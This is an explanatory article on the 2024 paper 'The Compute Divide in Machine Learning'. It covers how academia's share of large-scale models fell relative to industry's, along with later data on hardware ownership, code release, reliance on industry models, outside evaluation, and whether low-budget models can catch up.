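# "The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" (Besiroglu et al., 2024): academia, industry and the computing gap between them

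## What is the compute divide, and how large did the paper find it?

The compute divide is the difference between industry and academic laboratories in the computing power they can use for research in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. In this field, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model. Universities trained most of the field's largest models in the early 2010s, but a decade later companies trained most of them, which raised the question of who outside those companies could still build or check such systems.

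*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) measures this shift. Two of its authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Lennart Heim, were at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models. Besiroglu was also at MIT FutureTech, which studies progress in computing, as were Amelia Michael, Xueyun Luo and Neil Thompson. Sage Andrus Bergerson was at New York University. The paper's main finding is that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. It also links the divide to changes in what academics study and how often research teams release their code.

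### Counting training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, using many examples. Researchers measure a training run's compute as the total number of arithmetic steps, in floating-point operations (FLOP). They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, and the first is to count operations. Each connection in a neural network costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when an example passes forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about six operations per connection per example. In a typical language model the number of connections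 is close to the number of parameters, which gives the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation rate (the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves). Utilisation is usually 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, for example, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, which comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

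These estimates are rough. Epoch AI treats its best ones as accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. The estimates also cover only the final version of a model and leave out failed runs and trial experiments, so a laboratory needs a good deal more compute to do research than its published models account for.

### Why compute became a bottleneck

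*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traced training compute back to 1952. Until about 2010, it doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. Then deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field, and the doubling time fell to about six months. Starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies also trained models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the general trend.

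Better chips alone could not produce this growth. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years, while chips that double in performance every two years provide only a twofold increase. The remaining factor of eight has to come from using more chips or running them for longer, and both cost money.

Data had also been a limit, because people had to label it by hand. Besiroglu and colleagues say this changed with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled text or images. It made enormous amounts of data usable for training and left compute as one of the main constraints. They say even the medium and large versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could be too expensive for an academic project.

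The growth has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, describes a training run of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 million times as much, in February 2025.

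### Earlier work on the divide

The term "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated 2012 as the turning point because that year a neural network running on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games, unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences in other parts of computer science, which deep learning had barely touched, to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without that surprise.

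Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer, and those between 301 and 500 published five fewer. So the compute divide originally meant a gap between large firms and non-elite universities, with elite universities gaining alongside the firms. Besiroglu and colleagues compare industry with academia as a whole, so they don't measure the gap between rich and poor universities. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence on compute came from the vocabulary of the papers, and they attributed the divergence only partly to compute, since firms also had the advantage in data and hiring.

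In 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published a follow-up in *Science*. According to *Study*, Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, they found that industry produced the largest models 96% of the time and that its models were on average 29 times as large as academia's. Roughly 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Model size here means the number of parameters, which is only a stand-in for compute. The 2024 paper used estimates of training compute itself.

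### Who trained the large-scale models

Besiroglu and colleagues took their models from a database started by Sevilla and colleagues, which had grown to about 650 entries. To be included, a model had to learn from data, have experimental results, and be notable in at least one respect: 1,000 citations, historical importance, a state-of-the-art result, deployment in a notable setting, or wide use.

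For its own analysis, "The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" dropped deployment and wide use as selection criteria because they would have filled the sample with industry products. A company already has customers, so its model can reach millions of people where an equally good university model would not. The paper's examples of models that qualified only through these criteria include Stable Diffusion, Codex and AlphaFold2. Leaving out popular products removes mainly industry models, which biases the sample against the paper's conclusion. The paper also replaced the fixed citation threshold with a relative one, the top tenth of machine learning publications from the same five-year period.

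They then ranked each model by training compute against others of its time and called the top quarter "large-scale". A fixed threshold would not have worked over such a long period, because ordinary models of 2022 used more compute than the largest models of 2012. Finally, they classified a team as academic if all its authors worked at universities or similar institutions, as industry if they all worked at companies, and as a collaboration if it included both, with a small remainder under "other".

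Academic-only teams produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have led since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Collaborations between academia and industry have made up about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. These shares add up to more than 100% because the 81% is for one year, while the 20% is typical of a whole decade. The authors suggest that collaborations contributed to industry's lead because they often gave academics a route into company jobs.

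The 65% is the least certain of these numbers. Sevilla and colleagues had compute estimates for only 20 models from 2010 to 2016. The database was larger by the time of the 2024 paper, but the top quarter of early models probably still contained so few that a few additions could shift the share by several points. They could hardly make the fall from 65% to 10% minor. A fall in share is also compatible with universities training bigger models than before. With compute doubling every six months, a laboratory with a flat budget soon drops out of the top quarter.

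Anyone repeating the analysis today would need to check the definitions. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and admits models for costing more than a million dollars to train, a criterion that companies meet far more easily than academic labs. Epoch AI also calls any model above 10²³ FLOP "large-scale", whatever its date.

The imbalance was greater among the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters. Industry laboratories made 16 of them on their own, and academic institutions made one.

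The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. It used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model. Besiroglu and colleagues credit it to the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, apparently by mistake. *ProtTrans* (Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that, of the several models trained, only the ProtTXL models ran on Oak Ridge's Summit machine. ProtT5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, ran on Google's AI chips, using up to 1,024 cores at a time. The project was led from the Technical University of Munich and had co-authors at Google and Nvidia. Academia's largest such model thus depended on a company's hardware, which makes the divide look wider than it does in the paper's account.

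The authors infer that the divide may be less pronounced in China, because a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry came from Chinese research organisations. They mention the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored laboratory with unusually generous funding and compute. This is more a remark than a finding. The laboratory shows what the Chinese government will fund, but an ordinary Chinese university may have no better access to compute than an American one.

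### Hardware in conference papers

To compare resources more directly than counts of finished models can, Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and compared the peak speed of the hardware that teams reported. Industry-affiliated teams reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams, while some had about the same resources as academics.

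This comparison counts a university team with a single company co-author as industry, whereas the model count would treat it as a collaboration. Peak speed also differs from total compute used. A team that runs eight chips for a month has a lower peak speed but performs more operations than a team that runs 64 of the same chips for a day. The paper could estimate total training compute for only 109 of the 519 papers in a separate random sample from the same meeting, about one in five.

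Later work found the same lack of disclosure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the language model that extracted the data missed many cases. In a check on 312 papers, it found GPU numbers in 116, while human readers found them in 172.

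Hao and colleagues found no strong difference in hardware between papers with academic senior authors and those with industrial ones. This is consistent with the fivefold gap because most published research is small in scale on both sides, and the divide is mainly in who can do the exceptional projects. The median accepted paper used four GPUs but the mean was 46, so a few papers used vastly more than the rest. When the researchers compared whole institutions by computing speed, industry dominated the top of the range. Similarly, some industry teams at NeurIPS were no better equipped than academics, while nearly a third had hardware beyond any university's reach.

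### Why academics use less

Besiroglu and colleagues offer four explanations for the divide, and the first is cost. Chips are expensive to buy or rent, and research grants seldom cover many of them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) supports this with a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

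Training a large model means splitting it across many chips, keeping the chips synchronized and handling failures. Companies employ dedicated engineers for this, while a doctoral project usually has one student or a small team. When Epoch AI asked a few PhD students how they tuned their training runs for speed, most said they didn't and just waited for the run to finish. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that a university would get less out of the same chips than a company would.

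Companies also have easier access to large clusters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are leading cloud providers and AI laboratories, so their researchers can use company data centres free or at a reduced price and have ready access to specialists. Other AI companies have partnerships with cloud providers.

The fourth explanation is that academic interests are more varied, and many of the questions academics ask need little compute. A small improvement on a well-studied task can be worth a lot to a company but matter little to a scientist looking for something new. To that extent, the gap reflects academics' choices, and more hardware would not close it.

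It is hard to say how much of the divide is due to choice, because researchers choose their questions with their budgets in mind. A student with four GPUs does not propose a project that needs four thousand. The position paper *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, presented at a 2026 conference, argues that the concentration of compute itself shapes which questions people ask. The count of models in "The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" cannot separate choice from lack of money, because it leaves out both universities that never wanted to train a large model and those that could not afford to.

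## How does the divide affect what academics study, share and check?

Publication records also cover researchers who are left out of a count of finished models. Besiroglu and colleagues use these records to argue that academics have lost ground in compute-intensive topics and increasingly study models that companies trained. They expect influential models to get less outside scrutiny as a result. They have data for the first two claims, but the third is an inference, and the main measurement behind it is a small study of which NeurIPS teams released their code.

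### Compute-intensive topics

Besiroglu and colleagues studied research topics using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications. They measured how often abstracts in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, used words that suggest heavy computing. A 10% rise in the frequency of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The fall was steeper in language research, at 2.18% in machine translation, 2.43% in natural language processing as a whole and 2.76% in language modelling.

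To choose the words, the researchers collected abstracts of papers presenting models that took at least 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, then picked out the common words they expected to be associated with large-scale computing. Some are specific, such as "GPU" and "parallelism". Others, such as "size", "costs", "memory" and "days", are so general that an abstract about the costs of medical care would count. "GPT" is also on the list, although a researcher can query one of OpenAI's GPT models from a laptop. Random noise of this kind would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one, and the researchers say that other reasonable word lists gave broadly similar results.

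The direction of causation is a bigger problem. Companies may enter a field because it has become profitable, and bring large models with them. Company authors also use more of the listed words, and use grew by 33.0% in industry abstracts over the period, compared with 17.8% in academic ones. Companies entering a field could therefore raise the word count and lower the academic-only share even if no academic changed topic. A university team also stops counting as academic-only once it adds one company co-author.

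Even at face value, the association is modest. Each 10% increase in compute-related words is associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share, so the observed growth in these words would correspond to a fall of only about 3 to 6%. Academia's share of large-scale models fell much more, from 65% to 10%.

Academics still publish research on foundation models. Among the conference papers from 2022 to 2024 that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 papers on these models had academic senior authors and 1,425 had industry senior authors. This method counts a paper as academic even if most of its other authors work at a company, so it favours academia as much as the academic-only measure disfavours it. But the gap is too wide for this bias alone to explain.

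Academics seldom create foundation models from scratch. Only 13.3% of the papers concerned pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Another 36.1% dealt with adapting a model after that stage, and 48.7% with running it. Pre-training papers were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than the others, and the median paper in the whole collection needed four. The 13.3% includes industry's papers, so it does not prove that academics have retreated from pre-training, but it does show that a small laboratory can still do a lot of foundation-model research.

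Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that high-profile industry papers on language processing often deal with the engineering of large training runs, such as how to split the work across chips, save memory and keep training stable. Leading academic papers mostly leave these subjects out. The researchers give no counts, but the observation fits the lack of specialist engineers at universities.

Having less compute does not seem to keep academic papers from being cited, which makes the shortage matter less. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper with enough detail, they calculated GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest reported set-up by the peak speed of each GPU. In each year from 2020 to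 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had 84 to 90% of the total capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations.

Better-equipped teams had an edge, since the top fifth by hardware received more than the roughly 20% of citations expected if hardware and citations were unconnected. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a 3.5-point rise in a paper's citation percentile. Hardware added almost nothing to their model's ability to explain which papers did well.

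However, only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs. The measure also excludes computing on a company's servers, so a team that sends thousands of requests to a commercial model may report no GPUs.

The sample also includes only work submitted to conferences, and companies may withhold their most important results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, partly because publishing is an academic's job. Citation counts also leave out findings that companies don't publish.

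### Reliance on industry's models

Researchers who cannot afford pre-training can start from a model that someone else has trained. Besiroglu and colleagues measured this practice using Google's BERT, which became a standard point of comparison in language research. They searched NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2022 for BERT and two closely related models, and counted those that modified the model or studied its behavior, but not those that only ran BERT alongside other models. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

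The 3% figure is low partly because NeurIPS covers all of machine learning and the criteria exclude a lot of ordinary use. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the main language-processing conferences, and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model. The rate was 86% for both academic papers and papers with an industry author. Reusing trained models is therefore normal practice in both groups, but nearly all the models came from industry.

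Aitken and colleagues warn that reliance can lead to corporate capture, in which companies steer research towards their own interests, but they say their survey does not prove this. Besiroglu and colleagues say researchers tend to study what is available, so a company could steer outside researchers towards a problem by releasing a model that has it. When Meta released its OPT language models in 2022, for example, its researchers hoped outsiders would help reduce bias and toxicity. Companies that release models also get free testing, customers for related products and recruits who already know their tools.

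Outside research on bias and toxicity is still useful to the public as well as to Meta. If any research is being lost, it is on questions that need a kind of model no company wants to build, and counting the use of existing models cannot reveal that loss.

Since BERT, researchers have changed suppliers more than once. In Hao and colleagues' papers from 2022 to 2024, the most used model was Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, whether or not the developer publishes the training code and data. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family overtook Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

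Dunivin (2026) found the same change in scientific papers in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* He searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used a large language model between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0% and Llama's was 8.6%. Among papers that used several families, which are closer to AI research proper, 64.6% included GPT, 62.1% Qwen and 41.3% Llama.

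Scientists' growing use of open-weight models probably owes more to price, performance and familiarity than to a belief in openness. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2% for those with no visible link to China. Yet the Chinese-affiliated papers were slightly less likely than the others to use an open-weight model from elsewhere. In his words, scientific dependence is "being distributed rather than dissolved". Researchers can now choose between American and Chinese suppliers, but they still cannot build the models themselves.

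### Releasing code

Code lets outsiders repeat an experiment and find mistakes in it, so Besiroglu and colleagues treat its release as a sign of how freely industry and academia share their work. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 presented new machine learning models, and authors had released code for 69 of these (73%).

They then used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other factors through its odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The coefficient for the fraction of authors from industry was −1.52, with a p-value of 0.035. Since all-academic teams released their code 81.4% of the time, the prediction for all-industry teams follows in four steps:

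- odds for an all-academic team: 0.814 ÷ 0.186 ≈ 4.38
- effect of moving to an all-industry team: e^(−1.52) ≈ 0.219
- odds for an all-industry team: 4.38 × 0.219 ≈ 0.96
- probability for an all-industry team: 0.96 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 49%

The predicted rate of code release falls from 81% to 49% for industry-only teams. Besiroglu and colleagues describe these teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but the fall is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms.

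The estimate is very uncertain because only 25 papers in the sample lacked code. With the academic rate held at 81.4%, the coefficient's standard error of 0.719 gives a 95% range of about 19% to 80% for all-industry teams, so their rate could be far below the academic rate or almost equal to it. Time also mattered at least as much as affiliation, as the odds of releasing code in 2021 were more than eight times those in the base year.

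Other small surveys also found that academic papers share code more often. Aitken and colleagues found public code for 94% of academic papers at EMNLP 2022 and 75% of those with an industry author. In computer graphics, a field with its own code-sharing habits, *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) reports code or a working program for 45.4% of purely academic papers and 31.3% of those with industry involvement.

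*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more mixed results. It used language models to check 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five AI conferences, including NeurIPS, for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and a description of the hardware. The study made 378 comparisons, each covering one item at one conference in one year. Academic papers provided the item more often in 177 of them and industry-affiliated papers in 200, a difference consistent with chance. Academic papers led until 2017, and industry-affiliated papers have led since 2018.

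This undermines a general claim that academics document their work better, but it does not directly refute the code result, because the tally gives a description of hardware as much weight as the code itself. Coakley and colleagues suggest that selection may explain the change. The share of papers with industry-affiliated authors has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, and companies may now submit mainly work they are happy to share.

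Code sharing rose in both academia and industry, from 13% of empirical papers in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but it may have passed its peak. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the leading conferences it covers, and the decline at two of them began in 2023.

The models that attract the most attention are much less open than conference papers. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and open-sourced it for only four, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, was access through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Outsiders can test such a model's answers but cannot inspect its parameters or keep a copy for later comparison. The prediction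 that industry's lead would limit sharing therefore looks right for influential models, even though conference papers have become far more open.

### Scrutiny from outside

Besiroglu and colleagues infer that scrutiny will suffer, without measuring it, and their conclusion depends on every step of their argument. They reason that companies train most of the large models and share less than universities would, and that outsiders cannot properly test what they cannot obtain. They add that companies' own testing is unlikely to fill the gap, and that academics are well placed to do this work.

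Outsiders test industry's models a great deal. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing their models with 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a full account) for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, and developers' own averaged 0.77.

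The comparison favors outside evaluators because their studies entered the sample for having evaluated something, while a developer scored zero for each subject it left out. Still, there is clearly a lot of outside evaluation despite the compute divide. There is least of it on subjects where only the developer has the facts. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Reporting on environmental impact fell after the third quarter of 2023. Giving universities more GPUs would not improve reporting on either subject.

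Companies also have reasons to test their own products. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who understands a model's weaknesses can build a more valuable one. The developer can also watch how the model behaves with real users at scale, which a university rarely can. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that internal evaluators may currently have the most motivation and access to evaluate models well.

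Commercial pressure may reward only some kinds of testing. Customers and regulators find AI risks hard to judge, so a safer product may not sell better. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, fall on people who never bought the product. A company that pauses to test may also lose the market to one that does not. Reuel and colleagues found some support for this in interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Ten interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the fall in environmental reporting is consistent with these incentives.

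The case for academics rests on their independence. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a well-known 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. One of its Google-employed authors reportedly lost her job over it in late 2020, before the paper came out. A tenured professor would have been safer. The example also shows that company researchers can produce this kind of criticism, and that it requires the freedom to publish but not necessarily much compute.

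Academics may still lack that freedom if a company supplies their tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that independent evaluators must be able to choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue the work without a supplier's approval. Across 12 African evaluation projects, it found that researchers who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but the paper found no record that they ran the models. An academic who relies on free credits from a developer is in a similar position, because the developer can decline to renew them.

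Open-weight models offer a way around this, because a university can download one, study its internals and publish whatever it finds at a small fraction of the cost of training. Academics seem inclined to do so. In Aitken and colleagues' survey, 11 of the 50 academic papers analysed or interpreted existing work, compared with five of the 44 industry papers. These numbers are small, but they suggest that academics can still examine large models even if they can't train them.

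Open weights leave two gaps in what academics can study. Findings about a downloadable model may not apply to the closed systems that most people use, so Besiroglu and colleagues also want controlled access to those systems and independent audits. Open weights are also not enough to answer some questions about training. The most direct way to test whether particular data caused a harmful behaviour is to retrain the model without that data, and few universities could pay for even one such run for a large model.

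## Has academia's share kept shrinking, and does less compute mean weaker models?

Besiroglu and colleagues gave no numerical forecast, but expected that academia "will likely play a smaller role" in advancing the techniques behind large models, in scrutinising those models and in spreading them. Almost any further decline would fit that expectation. Academia's share of large-scale models had also already fallen from 65% to 10%, so it could not fall much further. Later data on models and hardware show whether the divide has kept growing, and researchers have separately studied how much weaker a model has to be when it is trained with less compute.

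### Model counts since the paper

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), academia produced one, industry-academia collaborations produced five, and other organisations produced two. The count uses Epoch AI's database as of 12 February 2026.

Stanford HAI's figure of one in 95 isn't directly comparable with the paper's 10%, because it counts notable models of every size, while the 10% covers only the top quarter of notable models by training compute. On its own, this difference should make the universities' share higher in Stanford HAI's count, since a small model can still qualify as notable by setting a record.

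Epoch AI's rules for what counts as a notable model have the opposite effect, because two of them favour companies. One sets a training-cost threshold of a million dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher. The other admits any model with more than a million monthly users, and Besiroglu and colleagues dropped wide use from their own criteria because it favours companies. The other ways to qualify are 5,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical significance and the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. A model released in 2025 had little time to collect 5,000 citations by February 2026, so a new university model has to qualify mainly through a state-of-the-art result.

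According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which charts the same database, a model counts as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry. Models outside the academic and collaboration categories can therefore still have academic authors, so academics may have helped build more models than the sector count suggests. Stanford HAI's separate tally by organisation lists four models from Tsinghua University alone in 2025.

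Some academic models may also be missing, because Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add less prominent ones. It is too early to calculate academia's share for 2026, since this delay would probably make the figure too low. Our World in Data still marked that year as incomplete when it updated its chart on 26 November.

None of this makes it plausible that academia still plays a large role. Even if the database had missed four out of every five academic models released in 2025, academia's share would be only about 5%. The count supports the paper's expectation, but it doesn't measure how far academia's share of large-scale models has fallen since 2022. That would require rerunning the original method, with its narrower criteria and ranking by compute.

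### Who owns the hardware

Hardware data provides a test that doesn't require judging which models are notable. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to have chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Lennart Heim worked on both this study and the 2024 paper.

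Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, with the rest in joint ownership. The public sector did not shrink in absolute terms. Its leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, but industry's grew 2.7-fold, and the difference compounds:

- growth of industry's lead in one year: 2.7 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.42
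- time for the lead to double: ln 2 ÷ ln 1.42 ≈ 2 years

The two growth rates are uncertain enough that the doubling time could be anywhere from a little over one year to more than five. But the ownership shares suggest the same pace. Over six years, private capacity went from about two-thirds of public capacity to more than five times as much, so the ratio grew eightfold, or doubled three times.

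By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The dataset counts many government laboratory machines like El Capitan as public, so universities' own share must be smaller than 15%.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so adding one system could noticeably change the shares. The data include about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are disproportionately private. The shift towards industry is therefore probably larger than measured.

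More recent estimates track chips instead of whole supercomputers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These data have no separate category for universities. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories under "other" owners, along with smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips and projects backed by governments outside the United States.

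OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so ownership figures don't measure how much computing they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, especially Google DeepMind's, which runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The totals also include the computing that serves customers. Research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's total, and that half is the fairer comparison with a university.

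Those five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs recommendation systems or serves cloud customers. Universities can rent cloud compute too, but most academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for it, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

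The divide has probably kept widening since Pilz and colleagues stopped collecting data. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so public capacity would have had to triple to keep its share, but Epoch AI found that it grew only 1.8-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The leading companies are also still increasing their spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

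### Can a fixed budget catch up?

A growing gap in compute need not produce a growing gap in what models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models built on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the 2024 paper that documented the compute divide.

It starts from a regularity in how language models learn. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower is better. Loss falls as compute rises, but by less and less each time. Gundlach and colleagues use this formula, in which C is the training compute in FLOP:

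loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

More compute can't reduce the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. It can shrink only the second term, and halving that term takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other is a frontier developer, who multiplies the budget by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, therefore grows at these rates:

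- fixed budget: 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold a year
- frontier budget: 1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57 ≈ 14-fold a year

Putting these into the formula, the 1.7 cancels out and the gap in loss after t years is

gap ≈ 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The part of the loss that compute can remove therefore falls by about 19% a year for the fixed budget and 34% a year for the frontier.

| Years | Frontier budget | Loss, fixed $1,000 budget | Loss, frontier | Gap |
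|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The frontier developer's lead grows at first and peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. The gap then shrinks because the frontier model has little loss left to remove, while the cheaper model is still improving. After ten years, the frontier developer spends about 336,000 times as much, but its lead is less than half what it was at the peak.

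A gap of 0.09 is still detectable, however. Gundlach and colleagues also give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is 0.20 and about 30, or a couple of sentences, when it is 0.09.

The timing is sensitive to the exponent relating loss to compute. With an older estimate of that exponent, the peak comes after roughly a decade instead of 3.3 years. The years are counted from when the fixed budget was last enough to train a leading model, which for $1,000 was 2017 by their estimate. For a university with more money, the count starts later and from a better model.

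Evidence from real models supports this only partially. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, converged quickly. But those prices are for using a model, not training it, and a rich company may have trained the cheap model too, perhaps by having it imitate a larger one. The convergence shows that a university can afford to use a good model, but not that it could train one.

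The evidence on training budgets, the comparison closer to the compute divide, was inconclusive. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a stand-in, which developers disclose only for open-weight models. The gap between models with about 7 billion parameters and the best models seemed to be constant or growing. This could fit the theory, which predicts that the gap for models of that size will peak around 2027. But the gap in the data was largest in 2023 and 2024, and if that peak was real, it does not fit the predicted path.

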